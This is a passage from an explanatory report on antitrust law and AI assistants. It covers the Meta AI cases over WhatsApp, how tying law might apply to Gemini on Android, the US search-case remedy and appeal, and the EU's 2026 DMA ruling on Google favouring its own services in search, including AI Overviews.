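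Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, conclude that the ruling lowers the threshold for proving abuse in digital markets. They are lawyers at Skadden, a firm that advises companies on competition law, and their reading seems right for ties like Google's. But the Commission still needs specific evidence that a practice can exclude rivals under actual market conditions. It had more than seven years of conduct to examine in the Android case, and would have much less in a case about a new assistant.

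### Meta AI in WhatsApp

The nearest case on an assistant began in Italy in July 2025, when the competition authority opened an investigation into Meta based on a tying theory. Meta had been adding Meta AI to WhatsApp since March without asking users first, according to LaPresse's *Antitrust investigation launched for alleged abuse of dominant position by Meta AI* (2025). The authority treated messaging apps and general-purpose AI assistants as separate markets and regarded Meta as dominant in messaging, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority opened investigation into Meta for alleged abuse of dominant position*. It also feared that users might become "locked in" to Meta AI, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Antitrust investigates Meta for pre-installing Meta AI on Whatsapp* puts it.

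In October 2025, Meta introduced new terms for businesses that connect their systems to WhatsApp, which excluded rival assistants altogether. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) widened its case in November to cover the new terms and imposed interim measures in December. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month, which did not at first cover Italy. *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (Armellini, 2026) reports that the Italian authority dropped its case on 8 June 2026 because the Commission had extended its investigation to Italy.

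A day later, the Commission ordered Meta to let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp free of charge, on the terms that applied before October 2025. Meta had already readmitted them in March 2026 for a fee, but *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) describes that fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. Meta said it would appeal. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's complaint that the Commission was giving OpenAI and other very large companies free use of a product that ordinary European businesses pay for.

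The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission has since published its full reasoning, rejecting Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. The investigation was still open then and has no legal deadline.

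The WhatsApp cases haven't settled whether building an assistant into a dominant app is tying. The Commission's order rests on a different theory, that Meta refused access to a system it had developed for outsiders and previously opened to them. Meta could comply fully and still keep Meta AI in WhatsApp's search bar. The Commission said in June that it was still investigating "all parts of the case", but its announcement doesn't mention pre-installation. The Italian authority did raise pre-installation, but closed its case without deciding the issue.

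### Gemini on an Android phone

Google would be tying the Gemini app to the Play Store if it licensed the store only to phone makers that also pre-installed Gemini. If Google instead paid makers to keep rivals off the phone, the issue would be exclusive dealing, as in the US case over search.

In a tying claim over Gemini, the tying product is more likely to be the Play Store than Android itself, since anyone can take Android's basic code without Gemini. The Play Store was also a tying product in the *Google Android* case. The European Commission found Google dominant in the worldwide market for Android app stores outside China, and the EU courts upheld its decision. An American plaintiff would need to prove market power with its own evidence.

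Gemini is very probably a separate product, on present evidence. Millions of people seek out ChatGPT or Claude regardless of which assistant came with their phone. The Italian competition authority also treated assistants as a separate market.

Google's best argument would be that an assistant that changes settings, reads the screen and works across apps may come to seem as much a part of the phone as the keyboard. The starter motor example shows why separate demand for assistants today may not settle whether they are a separate product. American courts can also look at whether companies without market power bundle the two, but this is less useful for phones than it was for computers in 2001, because Android and iOS run nearly all phones and there are few small competitors to observe.

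A court could rule separately on the app and the functions it relies on. Speech recognition built into Android might be part of the operating system even if Gemini, as a branded app with its own subscription, is not.

Bundling a free app can be coercive even if people can ignore the app. The customer in this example is the phone maker, which cannot get the Play Store without Gemini. That is true even though the maker can add ChatGPT and the phone's owner never has to open Gemini. In the EU, the Windows Media Player ruling clearly supports this view.

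American law is less settled. *Jefferson Parish* refers to forced purchases, and nobody pays a separate price for the basic version of Gemini. But Internet Explorer had no separate price either, and the appeals court still sent the tying claim back for trial. The court was willing to examine both the ban on removing the browser and the single price for the bundle. Google could more easily defend a Gemini app that device makers could leave out or owners could delete.

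The ability to ignore Gemini matters more to the next step, because it affects how many customers rivals lose.

Foreclosure of other assistants would probably be the hardest part of a tying claim to prove. In the Android case, few people downloaded rival search apps, and revenue share agreements kept those apps off more than half of devices. Assistants look different so far, since ChatGPT was well ahead of Gemini as people's main assistant in Zou's survey even though OpenAI has no phone operating system. Google could fairly argue that a tie has not shut rivals out if the largest one is still well ahead.

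The argument that ChatGPT's success shows rivals can compete with a bundled Gemini is weaker for newer assistants, which lack ChatGPT's head start. EU law covers conduct that can hold back rivals' growth or stop new ones from entering, so ChatGPT's success would not end the inquiry. The case would be stronger if the phone's main button also opened Gemini, or if Google withheld Android functions from other assistants. The Court of Justice has confirmed that authorities may consider connected practices together.

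A less obvious theory of harm is that tying Gemini to the Play Store might also protect Google's position in search. Some people now ask assistants questions they once typed into Google, and the tie might keep those people within Google's own services. EU law recognises harm in the dominated market and neighbouring markets, as well as in the market for the tied product. The theory fits the Android decision, in which the Commission concluded that Google had imposed its terms to protect search. But an authority would need evidence that assistants threaten Google Search and that the tie weakens that threat.

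In the United States, a court that followed the *Microsoft* ruling would examine the tie's actual effect on competition among assistants and weigh that effect against the tie's benefits. A plaintiff would have a difficult case on today's figures because ChatGPT is the leading assistant. The European Commission would have a better chance under EU law because it would be enough to prove that the tie is capable of excluding rivals.

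### The efficiency defence

Google would have serious arguments for including Gemini. An assistant that comes with the phone works from the first day and may help people who would never look for one. Engineers who design the assistant and the operating system together can make the assistant faster and give it abilities that an outside app would struggle to match.

Developers could benefit even more. If every Android phone had the same assistant, a taxi app's developer could add voice booking once and it would work for every customer. If each phone maker chose its own, the developer would have to support several assistants or leave some customers out. The *Microsoft* court took a similar argument about browser code seriously, partly because delays in spreading a common component can be expensive when software changes fast.

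Google also needs to fund Android. It argued in the EU case that requiring phone makers to install Search and Chrome allowed it to give Android away, which lowered their costs and helped new manufacturers enter the market. Gigaset cited its own entry as an example. If people move from search to assistants, Google may need Gemini to bring in some of the revenue that search brings in now. Finally, a mistaken ban may do unseen damage, since consumers never learn what an integrated product would have become.

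The main reply is that Google could keep most of these benefits without the tie. It could design Gemini to work closely with Android, offer it to every phone maker and let them decide whether to install it. Many would install it if it is as useful as Google believes. The benefits of installing an assistant on a phone also don't justify preventing the maker or owner from removing it.

The developers' argument is harder to answer because it depends on every phone having the same functions. But developers may need only a common set of functions in Android that any assistant could use, not the Gemini app itself. The *Microsoft* court made a similar distinction between browser code and a complete browser. It is uncertain how well this would work for AI, since two assistants may respond quite differently to the same request from an app.

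The General Court found that Google had not shown it needed the pre-installation terms to recover its Android costs. Google could make a similar argument with better evidence about Gemini, which is expensive to run. It would have to explain why a licence fee, or revenue from phone makers that chose Gemini freely, would not be enough.

Much of the evidence on both sides would be uncertain, so the burden of proof could decide the case. Under the American rule of reason, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefits. In the EU, once the Commission has shown that a tie can exclude rivals, the company must prove its justification. An American court might therefore allow a tie that the Commission could prohibit on the same facts about Gemini.

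## What did the US search case decide about defaults and Gemini?

The remedy in *United States v. Google*, a case about search, limits how Google can distribute Gemini in the United States, although no American court has found that distribution illegal. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had used exclusive contracts to protect monopolies in general search and in the text adverts that appear with search results. His final judgment of 5 December 2025 bars Google from using exclusive contracts for Gemini. Google may still pay for defaults and put Gemini in its own products. Both sides have appealed.

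### What Google paid for

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020, and 38 states and territories led by Colorado followed in December. The case centred on contracts that made Google the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. Google paid $26.3 billion under these contracts in 2021, almost four times its other search costs combined, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).

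Apple's contract was the largest. Apple first licensed Google Search for its Safari browser in 2002, without promising exclusivity. In 2005, worried that Yahoo might replace it, Google began paying Apple a share of advertising revenue to be Safari's only default. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to be allowed to choose another default and still receive a share of revenue, but Google refused. Mozilla had a similar but much smaller deal for its Firefox browser.

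Google's terms for Android phones were much like those in the European case. Phone makers received the free Play Store licence in return for putting Google's search bar on the home screen and pre-installing Chrome, which uses Google Search by default. Samsung and Motorola also signed revenue share agreements that barred them from pre-installing or promoting a rival search service. Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile, the main American mobile networks, accepted similar terms.

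### Exclusive in practice

Exclusive dealing can be legal in the United States, even for a monopolist. A court examines whether the contracts shut rivals out of a substantial part of the market, considering how long the contracts last and how easily the other party can end them.

Google argued that its browser contracts weren't exclusive because they contained no express exclusivity clause, Apple sold bookmarks in Safari to Bing and Yahoo, and any user could change the default.

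Mehta looked at how the contracts worked in practice, as the appeals court had done in *Microsoft* (2001). Google had bought the out-of-the-box default, by far the most efficient way for a search engine to reach people. This left rivals with routes that few people use. Many users don't know that their browser has a default search engine, or that they can change it.

The licence allowed Android phone makers to add a second browser or search bar, but only Samsung did, because makers think duplicate apps make a phone worse. The revenue share agreements then required companies that signed them not to add these duplicates. Makers and networks were free not to sign, but Mehta found that no rational company would give up the money.

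About half of all US search queries went through defaults that these contracts secured. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that, by Google's own breakdown, 28% of queries came through Safari or Firefox and 19% from Android devices. Another 20% came from copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves. The plaintiffs did not challenge that default, but it left rivals less of the market to compete for. The contracts also ran for years and were hard to leave, and Google's partners renewed them without seriously considering a rival.

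The American plaintiffs' case included Safari, so they could show much wider coverage than the European Commission had in its failed claim over revenue share agreements.

### From queries to revenue

Losing half the market is especially damaging in search because search engines use records of their users' queries and clicks to determine which web pages to store, what a misspelled query means and which results to show first. Better results attract more users, who bring in more advertising revenue, which pays for the next default contract.

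Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. It trained one part of its ranking system on thirteen months of user data, which Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect. Google's lead is especially large for unusual queries. The remedies opinion in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025) cites a week's sample of 3.7 million different phrases typed into Google or Bing. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

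The contracts also discouraged investment. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, could answer 60% of queries itself but closed within four years, partly because it had no efficient way to reach users. Apple could have launched a search engine, but Google's payments gave it a strong reason not to. Google could also raise text advert prices, often by 5% to 15% at a time, without considering what competitors charged.

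Mehta's finding on data is hard to reconcile with the estimate by Allcott and colleagues that Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly. The two conflict less over smaller search engines, because Mehta also found that extra data helps most when a company has little of it.

### The shifting burden of proof

Mehta followed the stages the appeals court set out in *Microsoft*. The plaintiffs first had to prove monopoly power. Google handled 89% of US queries in 2020, and a newcomer would have needed billions of dollars to build a competing search engine.

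The plaintiffs then had to make a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win if Google did not rebut it. They had to show only that the contracts reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to Google's monopoly. They did not have to prove that Google would have lost the monopoly without them.

Google then had to show that the contracts benefited competition. It argued that they gave people browsers that worked immediately, encouraged more searching, paid for better browsers and helped keep devices secure. Mehta rejected these defences, mostly because Google had not shown that the benefits required exclusivity. A browser can come with a working search engine even if its maker can choose a different one for some devices. Mehta also saw no evidence that competition for defaults had led search engines to improve.

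If Google had proved a benefit, the plaintiffs would have had to rebut it or show that the harm was greater, but the case ended before that stage.

A separate monopoly case about Gemini would have to start from the beginning, and proving monopoly power over AI assistants would be difficult on current figures. The plaintiffs avoided that problem by asking for limits on Gemini as part of the remedy in the search case.

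### How AI entered the remedy

No witness at the first trial, which began in September 2023, described AI assistants as a near-term threat to search engines. At the remedies hearing in 2025, the first witness made them a central subject. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of AI chatbots.

Mehta found that assistants answer many of the questions people put to search engines, but that people still relied on search to reach a particular website or to shop. Google was also combining assistants with search. AI Overviews had increased US Google searches by 1.5% to 2% and had potentially strengthened Google's position.

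Mehta called the field of AI assistants "highly competitive" and did not find that Google dominated it. OpenAI estimated its own US share at about 85% in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini. Rivals were also getting their assistants onto devices. Motorola, for example, had agreed to pre-install the assistant from Perplexity, an AI search company, though not on the home screen.

The remedies covered AI as a preventive measure. AI assistants might finally give Google serious competition in search, and Google could use its old methods to keep them away from users. Google itself had proposed some limits on its Gemini contracts, so much of the later argument was about how far the limits should go.

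### What Google can offer for Gemini

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) covers Gemini and any other Google AI product whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. It therefore excludes more specialised AI features in products such as Gmail and Photos. Most of the judgment took effect in February 2026, and it lasts six years. It applies to phones, tablets and computers sold in the United States, except those that run Google's ChromeOS.

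| What Google might do | Position under the judgment |
|---|---|
| License the Play Store, or any other Google app, only to phone makers that install Gemini | Prohibited |
| Pay a phone maker to leave ChatGPT off its phones | Prohibited |
| Pay for Gemini's placement only if the maker also installs Chrome | Prohibited |
| Pay for Gemini on one phone only if the maker puts it on others | Prohibited |
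| Pay a maker for three years of default placement under one contract | Prohibited |
| Pay a maker for one year of default placement | Allowed |
| Put Gemini on Google's own Pixel phones | Not restricted |

The rule about other phones applies to each phone separately, even within the same model. Samsung could, for example, accept payment for Gemini on some phones and sell others of the same model with a rival assistant.

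Browser makers get similar freedom. Google may pay Apple to make Gemini or Google Search the default in Safari, but it can't make that payment depend on what Apple chooses for Siri. A default contract must also expressly allow Apple to promote other search engines and assistants. (Apple's separate agreement to build its own models on Gemini raises different issues.)

Google wanted to keep multi-year contracts that partners could freely leave each year, an option it said they wanted. The plaintiffs replied that Google could still discourage partners from leaving, for example by increasing their revenue share every year. Mehta limited the contracts to one year because Google's earlier contracts had seen no meaningful rebidding. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) suggests that AI companies in particular could benefit from the yearly renegotiations.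 They will have more chances to bid, although Google can also bid every year.

### Gemini, Maps and YouTube

Mehta asked the two sides to draft a judgment together, but they could not agree on the wording. Google accepted that it could not require phone makers to take Search or Chrome as a condition of licensing Maps or any other app. For Gemini, it proposed a narrower rule that barred such a condition only on licences for Search, Chrome and the Play Store. Google could then have withheld Maps or YouTube from a phone maker that refused to install Gemini. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) calls the change a "semantic head fake".

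Google argued that Gemini played no part in the finding against it, and that Maps, YouTube and Gemini were not monopoly products. It added that Microsoft attached similar conditions to Copilot. It also cited the appeals court's warning that broad rules about future conduct can stop a company from finding new ways to serve consumers.

Mehta thought Google's version would defeat the purpose of the remedy. A court can prohibit conduct of the same type as the violation, even if the company applies it to a new product. The 2002 decree against Microsoft also covered technologies that were not part of the original case. Google had offered only its lawyer's statement about Copilot, and Mehta said the aim was to let others compete, not to give Google the same freedom as its competitors. The final judgment treats Gemini like Search and Chrome.

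This restriction goes further than ordinary tying law. A plaintiff in an ordinary tying case would have to prove that Google had market power over Maps or YouTube. Mehta did not require such proof, because a court can restrict a company that has broken the law more tightly than the law restricts everyone else. The ruling therefore does little to settle whether Microsoft or Apple could lawfully impose the same condition.

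The two sides also disagreed about unwritten conditions. Google wanted a rule against agreements that contained a prohibited condition. The plaintiffs pointed out that Google could then refuse to license the Play Store to any device maker that declined to install its search products, without writing the condition down. Google said it had no such plan. Mehta adopted the plaintiffs' wording, "Google shall not condition", which covers refusals as well as agreements.

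### Data and search results for AI rivals

The judgment also requires Google to help some rivals directly. AI companies can qualify if they plan to compete in the search market or with the companies in it. They must also meet security standards, pose no risk to US national security and renew their certification every year. Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that would have no difficulty renewing.

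Access to a search engine matters to AI companies because their assistants often look up web pages before answering, a technique called grounding. Witnesses said that a company could build an index good enough for 80% of queries fairly quickly. The remaining 20% are much harder because they require pages that few people visit.

Google must give each qualifying rival a single snapshot of information about its index. The snapshot lists web addresses, identifies duplicates and spam, and shows when Google first found and last visited each page. It does not contain the pages, so rivals must still collect those.

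Google must also share, at least twice, the user data behind two of its systems for ranking results. It can charge only the cost of supplying each kind of data. The plaintiffs had also asked for the data Google uses to train its Gemini models, but Mehta found little evidence that Google used people's search activity for that purpose.

Rivals can also buy Google's search results while they build their own systems. Each licence lasts five years and covers at most 40% of a rival's US queries in the first year, and the limit falls after that. It applies only to queries from human users and excludes "synthetic queries". An AI assistant may run several searches of its own to answer one question, and if those count as synthetic, the licence will be much less useful for assistants than for search engines.

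It will take time to find out how much these remedies help. Google asked Mehta to pause the data and search-results requirements during its appeal. Mehta refused the request as premature because the licence terms, privacy safeguards and list of qualifying rivals were all "far from established". Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google also accuses the Justice Department and the states of proposing measures that exceed Mehta's order.

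### Google's own products

The plaintiffs also asked for a ban on self-preferencing that would have limited how Google favours its own search and AI products. Mehta refused, finding "no legal or factual basis" for it. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that often opposes antitrust intervention in technology, explains that the plaintiffs had shown only that such conduct could harm competition in future. Mehta had considered one example of self-preferencing in the first trial and had not found it anticompetitive.

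Google can therefore keep placing AI Overviews at the top of its results page and featuring Gemini prominently on Pixel phones. The judgment deals mainly with conditions Google attaches to licences and payments, and Google needs no contract with a phone maker to change its own search page.

Mehta's refusal doesn't establish that these placements are lawful. The plaintiffs had never argued, for instance, that Google broke the law by making its own search engine the default in Chrome. A plaintiff could still challenge a placement of Gemini in a new case with its own evidence of harm.

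How the judgment applies is less clear-cut when Gemini is built into an app that phone makers license from Google. The judgment lets Google distribute Search, Google Assistant and its AI products in a single software package, as long as phone makers can switch off any product they decline to offer.

### Should Google be allowed to pay?

The plaintiffs wanted to ban nearly all of Google's search-related payments to phone makers, networks and browser makers. Without that money, these companies would have a reason to look for other search partners, and Apple might build its own search engine. A ban would also stop Google from using monopoly profits to buy future default placements.

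Mehta agreed with much of this reasoning but thought a ban on payments could backfire. He reasoned that most companies would probably keep Google anyway, because it is the best search engine and their customers expect it. They would receive nothing, while Google would save tens of billions of dollars on Apple alone. Companies that chose a rival would probably earn less than they do now, since some users would switch back to Google and the rival would no longer have to outbid Google.

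The lost income could also weaken small browsers, raise phone prices and leave Apple with less to spend on new features. Mehta could not say that any of this would happen, but considered the risk large enough to refuse the ban. He also found continued payments "more palatable" now that well-funded AI companies might be able to compete with Google for defaults. He did not consider a partial ban, for lack of evidence, and offered to revisit the issue if competition does not recover.

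*Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that the decision's remedies leave the central problem in place because Google can still pay for defaults. But Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, judges that Mehta mostly did a good job of fitting the remedy to the violation.

The Justice Department now argues that Mehta considered the issues in the wrong order. It relies on *United States v. du Pont* (1961), in which the Supreme Court said that courts have a duty to provide effective relief in government antitrust cases. The department reads this to mean that a judge must first decide what would restore competition, and may consider harm to outsiders only when choosing between remedies that would all work. Mehta never decided whether the remedy would work without a payment ban, though he accepted that continued payments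 could leave in place the forces that had kept the market from changing.

That is a strong objection to how Mehta reached the decision, but it doesn't show that a ban would succeed. If phone makers kept Google without being paid, rivals would gain no users and Google would have more money. The states respond, in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, that without a ban Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

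### The appeal

Google filed its main appeal brief on 22 May 2026. Google accepts much of Mehta's account of the facts and argues that those facts show fair competition. Apple and Mozilla chose Google because it had the best search engine and earned them the most money. Microsoft once offered Apple all the advertising revenue from Bing searches in Safari, but Apple still expected to earn less than it did with Google.

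Google also cites cases in which it did well without the default. Mozilla made Yahoo the default in Firefox in 2014, but users disliked it and Mozilla later went back to Google. Bing is the default on Windows computers, but Google has 80% of searches on them, largely because people download Chrome.

The government can concede that Google is better. Mehta called it the industry's best search engine and still found that Google had broken the law. The government argues that even the company with the best product may not use exclusive contracts to stop rivals from improving theirs. Google's advantages also came partly from the contracts, which brought it data and revenue that rivals could not get. Apple's refusal of Microsoft's offer can therefore support either side, since it may show how good Google was or how far behind the contracts had kept Bing.

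Google also says that Apple designed Safari to have a single default, and that a company cannot be liable for winning a position that only one search engine can hold. The government replies that Google insisted on holding that position throughout the United States. Having a single default on each device does not require Apple to choose the same search engine for every device, and Apple had asked for more flexibility. The government's argument seems better on the facts, although Google is right that its contracts left Apple free to promote other search engines in less prominent places.

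The outcome may depend more on the legal test. Google argues that Mehta used a test for causation to decide whether its conduct was improper. Almost any successful offer could help a monopolist keep its position, so a test based only on that effect might punish good products and attractive prices. The government replies that Mehta explicitly distinguished fair competition from the contracts' restrictions on rivals.

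Some supporting briefs go further than Google and call for a "but-for" test, which would require the government to show that the result would have been different without the conduct. They rely on *Rambus v. FTC*, a 2008 decision by the same appeals court. The test would protect companies from liability for contracts that made no difference, but it would be very hard to meet in search because nobody can observe how Bing or Neeva would have developed with ten years of access to defaults. The U.S. Department of Justice answers that *Rambus* did not change the test in *Microsoft*.

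Many of the companies that filed supporting briefs have money at stake. They include Apple, Samsung, Motorola and Mozilla, which Google has paid, and Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI, which compete with it. Cue testified that losing Google's payments would let Apple "do less". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that search was the biggest "no fly zone" for venture capital. Allcott and Gentzkow, two of the economists who ran the Bing experiment, also filed a brief, and their published results include findings that each side can use.

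Google argues that the remedy helps AI companies that the contracts never harmed. Today's assistants did not exist during the conduct at issue, and Mehta found that their makers compete vigorously and have plenty of capital. The government replies that the aim is to restore competition in search, and that AI companies may be the most likely to provide it. It also notes that Google proposed applying the contract restrictions to AI, and that in the Microsoft litigation the appeals court upheld a remedy covering new technologies.

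Google's objection is stronger against the duty to share data than against the limits on Gemini contracts. Those limits only stop Google from repeating conduct that Mehta found illegal, whereas data sharing directly benefits AI companies. But antitrust remedies can address future competition as well as past conduct, and a remedy that helped only traditional search engines might do little for competition if people are moving to assistants.

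Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the court to hear oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026. The court had not set a date when the government filed its final brief on 21 October, and a decision before 2027 is very unlikely. If the court overturns the finding that Google broke the law, the limits on Gemini will end, because they exist only as a remedy for that violation.

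## May a search engine put its own AI answers first?

The American search judgment leaves Google free to put AI Overviews at the top of its own results page, and US law has no general rule against that. EU law forbids Google from ranking its own separate services above similar ones from other companies. The European Commission fined Google for doing so in July 2026, but it did not find that an AI Overview is a separate service. Britain now lets publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews and requires Google to rank results fairly, but it has not banned Google from showing its AI answer first.

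### How a results page steers clicks

A search company can favour its own service in several ways at once. Suppose someone searches for a hotel in Lisbon. Google can list its own hotel service above the booking sites. It can give that service a large box with photographs, prices and filters, while each booking site gets a link and two lines of text. It can also use ranking rules that push the booking sites further down. Google can even recommend three hotels in an AI answer, and the person may never open another site.

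Ordinary click records don't show how much this matters, because the top result gets more clicks partly for being more relevant. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, separated position from relevance with a browser extension. More than 80 people used it for five months while searching as usual, making about 57,000 queries. For each query, the extension chose an arrangement of the page at random. The researchers then compared how often people clicked the same result in different places:

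**effect = click rate in the new arrangement − click rate in the usual arrangement**

Dividing the effect by the usual click rate gives the share of clicks that the result gained or lost.

| Change to Google's results page | Clicks lost by the result that normally comes first |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 42% |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Moved down, with adverts or shopping boxes added | 66% |

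A site that usually got 40 clicks from every 100 searches would get about 23 if it were moved down one place. The effects on Bing were larger, but less certain because participants used it much less.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues treat these figures as a minimum estimate of Google's power to steer traffic, since a company that can redesign the whole page could move more clicks than these modest changes did. But the group was small, and random changes from one search to the next can't show whether people would learn to look further down.

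A search engine may risk little by using this power. When Allcott and colleagues deliberately made Bing's results worse in an experiment, use of Bing did not clearly fall. A site that loses its place on Google may therefore lose much of its traffic even if hardly anyone leaves Google in response.

### Clicks on pages with an AI answer

Readers can still click a link in third place, but a complete answer may leave them with no reason to click anything. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of their visits to Google search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% on pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

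European publishers cite a similar effect in their complaints, with traffic falling by more than 34% when AI summaries appear, according to PPC Land's *Google rejects EU breakup demand in ad tech antitrust response*. That figure comes from companies with a strong interest in the outcome.

Neither comparison is as reliable as the rearrangement experiment, because Google decides which searches get an AI answer. It shows AI answers more often for full questions, and someone who asks a simple question might not have clicked much anyway. Google called Pew's method flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative. In August 2025, Google said total clicks from its search engine to websites were roughly stable year over year, but it published no data that outsiders could check. Even if the total was stable, some kinds of site could have lost a large share of their clicks.

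A fall in clicks doesn't prove harm to competition. Someone who wants the boiling point of ethanol is better off reading it at once than opening a page full of adverts. The concern is stronger if AI Overviews draw readers away from sites that would otherwise win them on quality, particularly when those sites wrote the material the Overviews summarise.

### Google Shopping

The European rule on favouring one's own services grew out of a case about Google's price-comparison service. Competing services, which collect offers from many online shops, relied heavily on Google for visitors. Google changed its search algorithm in a way that pushed them down the results, often by several places, and showed its own service in eye-catching boxes that they could not use.

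In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance in search. The General Court upheld almost all of the decision in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024.

The Court of Justice relied on the circumstances of the case: Google dominated general search, the comparison services could not effectively replace the visitors it sent them, and Google demoted those services but not its own. A similar case against AI Overviews under ordinary EU competition law would need its own evidence on each of these points, because the Court did not say that a dominant company always breaks the law when it favours its own product.

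Publishers say the parallel with the shopping case is close. The Independent Publishers Alliance, a group of smaller publishers, complained to the Commission in June 2025. According to a complaint published by Foxglove (2026), a British legal campaign group, Google "is repeating the same breaches" by demoting rivals and exploiting their content while promoting AI Overviews. The claim about exploiting content has no counterpart in the shopping case, which was about visibility, not who supplied the text in Google's boxes.

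### The July 2026 decision

Article 6(5) of the DMA turned the principle of the shopping case into a standing duty. A gatekeeper must not treat its own services more favourably in ranking than similar services from others, and its ranking conditions must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The Commission doesn't have to prove harm to enforce this duty or the DMA's other duties.

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission found that Google had been breaking this rule since the duty took effect in March 2024. *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) attributes €460 million of the total to search. The other €430 million was for restricting how app developers could tell customers about offers outside Google's app store. The search fine was 0.13% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while the DMA allows up to 10%.

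The introduction to the European Commission's decision in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) lists eight services: comparison shopping, flights, trains, lodging, Google Maps, translation, sports results and games. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, counts nine in the full text, because the Commission treats Google's listings of local places separately from Google Maps.

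The Commission asked three questions about each one: whether Google offers something distinct from, or additional to, its search engine; whether other companies offer similar services that also appear in Google's results; and whether Google treats its own service more favourably. The first question is the hardest, and the Commission found more than one way to answer it.

| Google's service | Why it counts as more than search |
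|---|---|
| Products, flights, trains, lodging and local places | Users can filter and compare offers on the page, with a view to buying or booking |
| Google Maps | The Commission had already designated it as a separate service in 2023 |
| Translation | Users can translate a phrase on the page, which is a different activity from searching the web |
| Sports results | Google relies mostly on data licensed from chosen suppliers instead of searching all websites |
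| Games | Google writes the games itself, and users play them on the page |

The decision orders Google to treat other companies' services on its results page as fairly as its own. Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties, and could appeal. The European Commission did not announce a required page design. It called changes Google was already testing for free shopping, hotel and flight results "substantial progress" and said it was still assessing changes to shopping adverts and sports results.

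Some of the companies that should benefit were cautious. The *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), issued through the European railway companies' association (CER) on the day of the decision, welcomed the finding but called practical compliance the unresolved "central issue". The concern is reasonable, because Google has argued with comparison services for years over whether its response to the 2017 decision treated them equally.

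### AI Overviews are missing from the finding

AI Overviews are not among the nine services, and Rijo reports that they are absent from the finding. The decision therefore does not rule on Google's placement of AI Overviews.

The European Commission is handling the issue in talks with Google. EU officials confirmed in April 2026 that the talks covered AI answers in search (Hirst, 2026, *AI chatbots, Google's AI overviews are on the radar*). When the Commission announced its €890 million fine against Google in July, it said that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode and that talks would continue. It gave no timetable (PPC Land, *EU fines Google 890 million euros and gives it 60 days*). The Initiative for Neutral Search, which campaigns against Google's self-preferencing, wants the ban on the practice to cover both features expressly (Tech Policy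 Press, *The high stakes behind the EU's 890m Google DMA fine*).

The talks may produce changes sooner than a formal case would. But rivals and publishers have less opportunity to challenge a private understanding, and it wouldn't settle the law for other search companies.

### A separate service or a better search result?

The competition lawyer Thomas Höppner, who has acted for companies complaining about Google, argues that AI answers serve a different purpose from a search engine. A search engine helps people find websites, whereas an AI answer can replace a visit to them. On this view, an AI Overview belongs in the same category as the sports and translation boxes.

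Some evidence suggests that AI answers are a separate service from search. People go to ChatGPT or Perplexity for written answers, so there is demand for them separate from the demand for a list of links. The preamble to the DMA also treats a group of results as a separate service if some users regard it or use it as one. And Google's model generates the text of its answers, much as Google develops its own games.

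Google has a strong reply based on the legal definition of a search engine. EU law defines it as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format" in which they can find related information, and a paragraph with links is such a format. An AI Overview also draws on pages from across the open web, unlike the sports box, which depends mostly on licensed data. Search engines have answered simple questions on the results page for years, with weather forecasts, calculations and short extracts from websites.

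Google can also point to Microsoft's Bing and several smaller search engines, which show AI answers above their links. None of them dominates search, so they presumably do this because users like it. The *Microsoft* court gave weight to similar evidence about browsers.

Equal treatment would be harder to arrange for AI answers than for shopping results. Google can give several price-comparison services the same kind of box, but showing five AI answers to every question would be impractical. Asking a rival's model to respond would add costs and delays, and would mean sharing users' private searches with the rival. Google could move its own answer below the links or let people switch it off, but neither change would make a rival assistant visible.

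Part of that difficulty is deciding which rivals count. Under the second step of the Commission's test, someone else must offer a similar service that also appears in Google's results. ChatGPT's home page appears there, but its answer to a particular question normally doesn't. Publishers fit the test more easily. The Commission compared Google's sports box with ordinary sports sites such as Kicker and L'Équipe, so it might compare an AI answer about a football match with them too. Google could give those sites more prominence without displaying anyone else's AI.

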